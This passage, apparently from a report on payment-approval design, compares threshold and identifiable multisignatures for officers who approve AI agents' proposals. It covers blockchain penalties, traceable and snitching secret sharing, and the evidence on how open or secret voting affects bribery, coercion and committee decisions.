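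### Taking deposits from individuals and groups

Ethereum's validators put down deposits and vote on new blocks. Ethereum penalizes each validator who signs contradictory statements, which discourages validators from supporting several competing versions of the blockchain at once, as Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) note in *Secret Sharing with Snitching*.

In terms of the model, q is high because anyone who sees both votes can report them, and the network can collect F because it already holds the money. Validators who signed only one of the statements lose nothing.

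Networks that use private threshold signatures can't identify colluding signers from the signature alone. One example is tBTC, a token backed by bitcoin that groups of signers hold in shared wallets. In the original design, Keep Network treated a signature that nobody had requested as proof of fraud, and the system seized the signers' bonds. The proof identified only the group's key, so the penalty applied to the whole group.

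The group also shared the cost of less serious failures. According to Keep Network's *Staking risks*, if a group failed to complete a withdrawal in time, the system auctioned its bond and divided what was left between the group and whoever reported the failure. Threshold Network documents a later version in which a fraud challenge likewise identifies a wallet's public key and a signature, but no individual member.

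A group penalty is fair if every member has to sign, because everyone penalized took part. If only t of n members have to sign, up to n − t of those penalized may be innocent.

THORChain's *Vault Behaviors* describes vaults with about 20 operators each, at least 67% of whom (14 of 20) must sign. If a vault sends money without authorization, the network can take up to 1.5 times the amount sent from the bonds of the "participating vault members". Two-thirds of the penalty goes to the affected pool of funds and a third to THORChain's reserve. The document doesn't explain how the network would tell the 14 who signed from the other six. THORChain's procedure for assigning blame is a form of identifiable abort, so it doesn't identify the signers of a successful theft.

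### One thief with a whole vault's key

In May 2026, a thief took about $10.7 million from a THORChain vault without needing 13 accomplices. THORChain (2026) reports that a new operator joined the vault on 13 May and took part in routine signing for two days. The operator exploited a weakness in the network's threshold ECDSA software to rebuild the vault's complete private key, and on 15 May used the key to send the money out directly, without running the signing protocol. A second report by THORChain (2026) describes the theft as a cryptographic attack on the threshold signing process.

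The network discovered the theft within minutes because the vault held more than 1% less than its recorded balance. But the signatures on the stolen payments were valid under the vault's key and didn't identify anyone. Investigators found the operator by tracing payments on the blockchain that linked the operator's node to the addresses that had received the stolen money. Without that link, the operator might have been much harder to find.

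A penalty of 1.5 times the loss would have been about $16 million, or $800,000 for each operator in a vault of 20. Innocent operators would have paid 95% of it. The recovery plan in THORChain's *ADR 028* instead drew first on the network's reserve and then on savers' deposits, with treasury funds covering the remaining loss in pools that had no savers. It took no money from the vault members' bonds.

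If the operators had used separate keys, the vault would have had no shared key to rebuild. The thief would have needed 13 other operators' keys, and the signatures would have shown whose keys they were.

### Pooling shares and pooling keys

Ana, Ben and Chloe can do what the THORChain thief did without a software flaw. They can pool their shares once, rebuild the company's private key and each keep a copy. From then on, any of them can approve payments alone, and the signatures will look like ordinary approvals by three officers.

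Refreshing the shares wouldn't stop the colluding approvers, because the key stays the same. The company would have to change its public key, but it might not know that it needed to.

The conspirators' one reason not to rebuild the key is that each of them could then steal from the company without sharing the proceeds. They could avoid that risk by running FROST together for each fraudulent payment instead.

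With separate keys, the three can also give each other copies, so any of them can produce all three signatures. But every approval they make this way names Ana, Ben and Chloe, and they couldn't replace Ana's name with Dev's. By sharing her key, Ana would also let Ben and Chloe put her name on payments she knows nothing about.

The difference grows with each fraud. If the company has a 10% chance of discovering each fraudulent payment, it has a 65% chance of discovering at least one in ten. With pooled multisignature keys, one discovery is enough to identify all three owners, and the auditor can then look for other payments with the same three names. With a rebuilt threshold key, the company could have no names even after discovering all ten payments.

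### Tracing shares that someone sells

Ana and Ben can't rebuild the key without a third share, but they could sell the two they have. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan proposed traceable secret sharing in 2021 to discourage this. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* describes a hypothetical buyer who advertises online, offers each holder $100 for a share and promises that nobody can prove they sold it. To keep that promise, the buyer gives each seller a program that removes any identifying details from the share. Another program rebuilds the secret from the results.

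The scheme adds two algorithms to ordinary secret sharing. A tracing algorithm takes the buyer's programs, the altered shares and the dealer's records, and outputs a seller's name with evidence. A judging algorithm checks that evidence. The dealer must not be able to frame an honest holder, even with everyone else's help.

Shamir's method alone can't guarantee this, because the dealer knows every share and could stage a sale. In the new scheme, each holder's share has two parts. One contains a secret that the dealer doesn't know, which prevents framing. The other contains a share of a secret that only the dealer knows, which makes tracing possible.

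The construction works only when t is at least 4, so it wouldn't suit the company's three-of-five rule. It also needs very long shares. Boneh, Partap and Rotem's *Traceable Secret Sharing* puts their length at the square of the secret's length, or 65,536 bits for a 256-bit secret. The paper's own schemes need shares only twice as long as the secret.

In this model, Ana and Ben sell a program that contains their two shares. The buyer enters a third share, and the program outputs the key. An investigator who obtains the program can identify the sellers by entering made-up shares and watching how the output changes, without looking at the code.

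In the company's earlier example, arithmetic wraps round at 31, and Ana and Ben hold the heights of the curve at positions 1 and 2. The investigator proceeds as follows:

1. At position 3, the investigator enters a height of 0 and then a height of 1. The output rises by 1.
2. At position 4, the same change makes the output rise by 21. This is 1/3 in this arithmetic, because 3·21 = 63 wraps round to 1.
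3. At position 5, the output rises by 26, which is 1/6 because 6·26 = 156 also wraps round to 1.
4. The investigator inverts these results to get 1, 3 and 6, and finds the parabola that has those heights at positions 3, 4 and 5. It is (z − 1)(z − 2)/2.

The parabola is zero at positions 1 and 2, so the program contains Ana's and Ben's shares. The method works because each rise is the Lagrange coefficient of the made-up share, and that coefficient depends on the positions of the other two shares. In the real scheme, each holder has a random position from an enormous range, so a false match is extremely unlikely. Storing the position with the height doubles the share's length.

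This method assumes that the program treats each query independently, but sellers could run an online service that remembers earlier queries and changes its behavior when it suspects a test. Boneh and colleagues' second scheme needs only one successful query, so it may help against such a service. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proves an impossibility result for tracing when the program remembers earlier queries.

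*Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that the guarantees of all the earlier schemes also fail for some simpler programs, which sellers can easily build. It proposes stronger definitions and new schemes that meet them.

For the company, the main limitation is that tracing works only when fewer than t officers sell their shares. Ana, Ben and Chloe could rebuild the key and sell that instead, and Boneh and colleagues point out that the key contains no trace of who rebuilt it. Traceable secret sharing might deter two officers from selling their shares to an outsider, but it does nothing about three officers who approve a fraudulent payment.

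### Giving conspirators a reason to report each other

Dziembowski and colleagues address collusion by t or more holders. In secret sharing with snitching, each holder puts down a deposit with a judge, which can be a program on a blockchain. If the holders rebuild the secret before they are allowed to, at least one of them obtains evidence against another and can send it to the judge, which confiscates that other holder's deposit. Each conspirator therefore has to worry that an accomplice will report them first. Even the dealer and all the other holders together can't fabricate evidence against an honest holder.

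However, conspirators can use multiparty computation, which lets people compute a result from their private data without revealing it to each other. They could rebuild the secret this way without seeing each other's shares, so nobody would have anything to report.

Dziembowski and colleagues make it impractical to rebuild the secret through multiparty computation by requiring a huge number of hashes. A single computer can compute them quickly, but multiparty computation is far slower. The security proof assumes that conspirators can't do enough of the hashing jointly in the time available. One of them therefore has to do some of it on their own machine, and the record of those computations is evidence of the collusion.

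The scheme can't help if one person controls t shares, because that person has no accomplice to fear. The evidence also becomes meaningless once the holders have lawfully rebuilt the secret. The scheme suits sealed bids or embargoed documents, which everyone will eventually see, but is a poor fit for the company's signing key, which the officers should use for years without rebuilding it.

Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) strengthened the scheme against conspirators who get help from a trusted third party. Their version also removes the need for honest users to compute any hashes jointly.

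*Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues) makes no assumption about how the conspirators rebuild the secret. In its simplest mechanism, the first holder to prove knowledge of the secret receives a reward and all the others pay a penalty, so a conspirator who expects someone else to report first has good reason not to join.

This works under a three-of-five rule if at most one officer is malicious, meaning willing to cause harm even at a personal loss. With two malicious officers, a third who cares only about money could join them, win the race and collect the reward. The mechanism would then penalize the two officers who didn't collude, just as the company's group penalty would. It can't rule them out because any three officers could have rebuilt the key.

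Gong and colleagues solve this by allowing only certain quorums. In one example, seven people may approve in only seven of the 35 possible trios, chosen so that any two people are together in exactly one permitted trio. If two conspirators report, the mechanism can identify the third, and people who didn't collude aren't penalized.

The restriction makes the group less reliable. Three absences can block every permitted trio, whereas an ordinary three-of-seven rule is blocked only by five. In this small example, the mechanism is guaranteed to deter collusion only if none of the seven is malicious.

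The company would have even less choice, because with five officers it could permit only two trios that share no more than one member. If it chose Ana with Ben and Chloe, and Ana with Dev and Eli, Ana would have to approve every payment, so none could go out while she was on holiday. With separate keys, the company could identify the signers and still allow all ten trios.

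## Whether recorded names make bribery and coercion easier

The proof that lets a company punish the signers of a fraudulent payment would also help someone bribe them. Suppose the owner of the fake supplier offers Chloe $50,000 to approve the $4 million payment. If the signers' names are recorded in the approval, the owner can wait until the money arrives and pay Chloe only if her name is there.

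### Approvals as receipts

Elections use secret ballots largely to make bribery and coercion harder. A voter can take a bribe and still vote for the other side, and since the buyer can't tell, there is little reason to pay. Designers of electronic voting systems also aim for receipt-freeness, which means that voters can't prove how they voted even if they want to.

An identifiable multisignature has the opposite property, because a briber can check who signed as easily as an insurer can. Chloe's boss can also check, and might threaten to fire her unless she approves the payment.

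A briber who can see every vote may not need to spend much. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) describes a developer who needs two of three neighbors to approve a land sale that would hurt all of them. The developer promises each neighbor a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation if that vote turns out to be decisive. Each neighbor is better off voting yes whatever the others do. All three therefore vote yes, no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays only three pennies in total.

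The same offer could work on the company's officers if all five signed. The briber would promise each of them $1 for signing, plus full compensation if exactly three signed, and would pay $5 in total. But signing usually stops once three officers have signed. Every signature is then decisive, and the briber owes all three full compensation.

The trick also assumes that voters care only about the outcome. Dal Bó finds that bribing a committee is no longer almost free if members suffer for casting a bad vote whatever the outcome, for example by angering the people they represent. Recorded names expose signers to this kind of harm. In the earlier example with a 30% chance of discovery, each named signer expected to lose $1.5 million, so a briber would have to offer three officers more than $4.5 million to steal $4 million.

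In Dal Bó's model, secret voting is therefore better when members mainly fear the decision itself, and public voting is better when they mainly fear the consequences of their own vote. The company's officers seem closer to the second case, because they could lose their jobs over how they vote, while the $4 million isn't their own money.

*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019) looks for the cheapest bribes that guarantee a proposal will pass. The buyer's best strategy is to offer small bribes publicly to a large majority of members, who accept because they expect the proposal to pass anyway. Transparent voting lowers the price in this model, and so does having members vote one after another, as the company's officers do. A stricter majority requirement, combined with diversity among members, raises the price. The company could apply this result by requiring four approvals,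 whichever kind of signature it uses.

### Signers as targets

Names on a public ledger also help people who would threaten approvers rather than bribe them. A thief who reads a year of approvals and finds that Ana and Ben sign nearly everything will try to break into their laptops first. A hostile state that wanted an AI agent to do something harmful could look for approvers who have relatives within its reach.

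Hiding which officers signed does little against such attackers if everyone knows who the officers are. The company's website may name all five, and a thief can threaten any three of them without knowing who signed last time. Past signatures are more useful to an attacker when there are fifty possible approvers.

Hiding approvers' names protects them better against revenge. Suppose three officers approve an agent's proposal to close a violent customer's account. A private threshold signature on the approval doesn't reveal to the customer which three approved it, but an identifiable multisignature does if the company publishes the approval and the list of keys.

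### What a private signature hides from a briber

In a group of five, the result of a vote can reveal a great deal about how one person voted, unlike the result of an election, which reveals almost nothing. If the supplier's owner bribes Ana, Ben and Chloe and the payment goes out, all three probably signed, because an honest officer who checked the supplier would have refused. The owner can simply promise to pay the bribes once the money arrives.

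FROST makes bribery riskier for the briber when other officers might approve anyway. If Dev and Eli were careless enough to sign, only one of the three bribed officers would have to sign, and the other two could still collect their bribes.

Chloe can remove that doubt by giving the briber a receipt. Every FROST signer receives the list of signers and their nonce points, so she can save that list and hand it over with her partial signature. The briber uses the list to recompute R, confirms that it matches the published signature, and checks her partial signature as the coordinator would. Chloe couldn't invent a suitable list afterwards, because changing any point on it changes all the binding factors. Three officers who had pooled their shares could have faked her contribution during signing, but the briber would still have received the payment.

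Other participants can also confirm who signed, without Chloe's help. One may be enough, since the coordinator and every signer have the list, although Blockchain Commons describes FROST signers as hidden unless "multiple parties conspire to reveal information". A briber who has already recruited Ana can ask her whether Chloe kept her promise.

This weakens the comparison with a secret ballot. Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2022), in *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, assume that members can't prove afterwards how they voted. They note that if members could, those who had voted correctly would reveal their votes, and secret voting would in effect become public.

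The company could make receipts harder to produce by using signing devices that don't let officers copy the list or their partial signatures. But election officials control the polling booth, whereas Chloe may be signing at home with the briber watching her screen.

A briber may not need real proof. Ascencio and Chang, in *Does Vote Buying Undermine Confidence in Ballot Secrecy?*, argue that vote buying survives under secret ballots partly because the offer itself makes voters doubt that their ballots are secret. In their survey experiment in Mexico, receiving goods from a candidate reduced voters' confidence in the integrity of the ballot. The supplier's owner could tell Chloe that a friend runs the coordinator, and she might believe it, particularly if she doesn't know how FROST works.

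### Hiding who refused

Dev has more to fear from his boss than from a briber. He refused to approve the payment, and a boss who wanted it to go through might punish him.

An identifiable multisignature from Ana, Ben and Chloe shows that Dev and Eli weren't in the quorum, but not that Dev refused and Eli was on holiday. An officer might also be missing because three others had already signed. A private threshold signature also hides who was absent, since Dev could have been one of the three signers.

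The ambiguity shrinks as payments accumulate. If every trio were equally likely to sign, Dev would have a 40% chance of missing any one payment and about a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing ten in a row. If his name is missing from all ten payments to one supplier, and he was in the office each time, his boss can reasonably guess that he objects to that supplier.

A boss could also remove the ambiguity by asking all five officers to sign every payment, although the rule requires only three. Any missing name would then look like a refusal. To prevent this, the company could close each request as soon as three officers have approved it.

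Signed refusals would help an investigator reconstruct what happened, but they are more dangerous to Dev than a missing name because they show clearly that Dev refused. The company has to decide who may see the refusals separately from who may see the approvals.

### Experiments with open and secret votes

Fehrler and Hughes (2018), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested how openness affects a committee's decisions when nobody offers bribes. In their experiment, 132 students in Zurich played 20 rounds in groups of two voters and one observer.

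In each round, a coin toss selected a blue jar or a red jar, and the voters had to decide which it was. Each voter had a 25% chance of being well-informed and receiving a ball that always matched the jar. The others received a ball that matched it 55% of the time. The voters exchanged messages, chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The group chose red if both voted for it and blue otherwise. The observer then learned the correct answer and estimated how likely each voter was to have been well-informed. Voters earned more when the observer's estimate for them was higher.

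Choosing red is like approving an AI agent's proposal, because it needs enough votes, while choosing blue is like leaving things as they are. The table shows the share of wrong decisions reported in the draft by Fehrler and Hughes (2016).

| What the observer could see | Wrong when blue was correct | Wrong when red was correct | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group's decision | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
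| Each person's vote | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| Votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

Showing the votes roughly halved wrongful approvals but greatly increased wrongful refusals. The overall error rate rose from 27.0% to 30.8%, but this difference is only about one standard error, so it could be chance.

When the observer could see everything, poorly informed voters had a reason not to switch sides, because switching would reveal that they were poorly informed. This matters most when a well-informed voter's ball was red, the other voter's ball was blue, and red was correct. Such pairs never made a mistake in secret, but chose wrongly 44.8% of the time when the observer saw both the votes and the discussion. They still chose wrongly 22.6% of the time when only the discussion was hidden, although Fehrler and Hughes had expected hiding it to solve the problem. Some well-informed voters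 did not share their information truthfully.

Whether the company would want this trade depends on how many proposals are bad and how much more harm a wrongful approval does than a wrongful refusal. If half of all proposals were bad, showing the votes would be worthwhile once a wrongful approval did about 1.6 times as much harm. If only 5% were bad, it would have to do about 30 times as much. That could easily be true of an irreversible $4 million transfer, but not of an order for office chairs.

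These figures are a rough guide at best. The voters' pay depended only on the observer's estimate of them, not directly on whether the group chose correctly, and they faced no bribes or angry bosses. Any one of them could block a change, whereas the company can turn to another officer if one refuses. The voters also received their information independently. The company's officers may all be reading the same summary from the agent whose proposal they are judging, so they might learn less from each other in secret discussion.

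Mattozzi and Nakaguma study a similar problem in which members also have private interests and can abstain. In their experiment, informed people with a strong incentive to vote wrongly were more likely to vote correctly when the vote was public. When that incentive was weak, uninformed people were more likely to abstain if the vote was secret, leaving the decision to those who knew more. A public record might therefore restrain Chloe if she knows that the supplier is fake, but push Ben to approve a payment he doesn't understand so that he won't look incompetent.

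*Social Pressure, Transparency, and Voting in Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2019) presents a model in which organizations may adopt public voting when members fear blame too little and secret voting when they fear it too much. Officers who approve forty proposals a day without reading them probably fear blame too little.

### Deals between voters

Officers can also bribe each other with favors. Ana might approve Ben's doubtful payment if he approves hers next week. Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) studied this in an experiment where people voted on a series of proposals. Participants often traded votes when the ballots were open, but with secret ballots they couldn't tell whom to reward.

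Evidence from real judges in figure skating suggests the opposite. The International Skating Union made judges anonymous after a scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, arguing that anonymity would discourage deals because judges could secretly break them. But in Good Authority's *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, the economist Eric Zitzewitz reports that judges' biases became about 20% larger. Anonymity also stopped outsiders from monitoring individual judges. The union ended anonymous judging two years after the 2014 Games, according to Eurosport's *Despite reforms, figure skating battles scoring flaws*.

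The union changed other parts of the scoring system at the same time, so anonymity may not have caused the whole increase. Still, skating resembles the company's problem because the judges had loyalties that outsiders wanted to detect, and those outsiders could compare each judge's scores with everyone else's. But if nobody examines the company's record of approvers, would-be traders will get information from the names and have little to fear.

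### Publishing the discussion at the Federal Reserve

The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, the FOMC, unexpectedly became more open in 1993. Members had believed that staff erased the recordings of their meetings, but in October most of them learned that staff had kept written transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones.

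Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared what 19 members said in the four years before and after the discovery. In the part of the meeting on interest-rate policy, the average member made 15.7% fewer statements and asked 29.4% fewer questions, but spoke 29.9% more words. The debate became more like a series of prepared speeches. Some of the drop in statements may be due to editing, because the Fed began tidying the transcripts after 1993.

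To separate the effect of publication from other changes, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with experienced ones, who had less need to build a reputation. Newer members became more reluctant to disagree with the chairman during the policy debate. But they also cited more data when discussing the economy, and the topics they raised had more influence on later discussions. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as important as the harm from conformity.

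Fehrler and Hughes note that the Fed was already publishing members' votes before 1993, so this evidence is about publishing discussions rather than names. It is more relevant to whether the company should publish the officers' reasons and objections. The committee also met eight times a year and had weeks to prepare, while someone supervising an AI agent may have minutes.

Public votes can also hide disagreement. Calomiris (2020) reports that Fed governors cast 4 of the 76 dissenting votes between 1994 and 2013, and argues that they negotiated embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. The presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks cast the other 72 under the same publication rules, so publicity alone can't explain why the governors dissented so rarely. But the company should still expect people to raise some objections privately, where neither signatures nor logs will record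 them.

### Four ways to limit disclosure

The company doesn't have to choose between telling everyone who signed and telling no one. The table compares four intermediate arrangements.

| Arrangement | Against bribery | Against coercion | Against concealment by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an outside auditor sees names | Outsiders can't check, but signers can give them proof | Hides signers from outsiders, but not from a boss who controls the coordinator | Works if the auditor is independent |
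| Names published after a delay | Briber must wait or ask for proof | Protects signers until publication | Works if the company can't cancel publication |
| Pseudonymous keys and a sealed registry | Signers can prove which key is theirs | Patterns may reveal who is who | Works if an outsider holds the registry |
| Sealed objections sent to an auditor | Officers can report offers | Officers can report threats, even after signing | Works if the auditor acts on them |

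Showing names only to an auditor keeps them off the public ledger while preserving most of the deterrent. The company could use a TAPS, or separate signatures that only the gate and the auditor see. In either case, the coordinator or the gate's administrator may learn the names, and so may a boss who controls those systems. The company could have an outside firm run the systems instead. As with the tracing key, a regulator or insurer should have independent access in case the auditor doesn't report a fraud.

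Delaying publication of the names works best against retaliation. By the time the names come out, the officers may have changed jobs, and the company can replace their keys before a thief learns whose devices to attack. A briber can get around the delay by promising to pay on publication, though Chloe would have to trust the briber for five years. The auditor should see the names immediately, because investigators can't wait five years to learn who approved a fraud.

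The Fed's experience also shows why the company shouldn't control the release. Fed chairman Alan Greenspan was at first evasive when the House Banking Committee asked about the transcripts, and he argued that releasing a verbatim record would stifle discussion. A company embarrassed by a bad approval could make the same argument. The company should therefore deposit the record with an outsider and fix the publication date in advance.

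With pseudonymous keys, the public sees that keys 1, 2 and 3 approved the payment, while an outside registry holder knows that they belong to Ana, Ben and Chloe. An insurer can detect that key 3 was used to sign two contradictory approvals without learning whose key it is. But anyone who connects key 3 to Chloe can identify all her other approvals under that key. Giving each officer a new key every few months would limit how many approvals one such connection exposes.

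Pseudonyms offer little protection against bribery, because Chloe can prove she owns key 3 by using it to sign any message the briber chooses. Her boss can demand the same proof. The company could also put false names in the registry, so each officer should check their own entry and keep a copy signed by the registry holder.

Sealed objections protect Dev more directly. Each officer's device could send the auditor an encrypted message about every proposal, always of the same length and usually containing nothing. If Dev objected, he would put his reason in the message, and his boss couldn't tell from the network traffic. If Chloe's boss forced her to approve a payment, she could sign it and then report the threat through the same channel.

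The auditor would need authority to stop a payment, and using it could expose the person who objected. If the auditor froze the $4 million minutes after Dev opened the proposal, Dev's boss would suspect him. The auditor could make Dev's objection harder to infer by also freezing some payments at random for routine checks.

Sealing Dev's objection would also keep it from Chloe, who might have refused to sign if she had known. The auditor could pass on Dev's reason without his name, so Chloe's screen would show that the supplier's address was a car park. She could then check the address herself before signing, though with only five officers she might guess who had objected.
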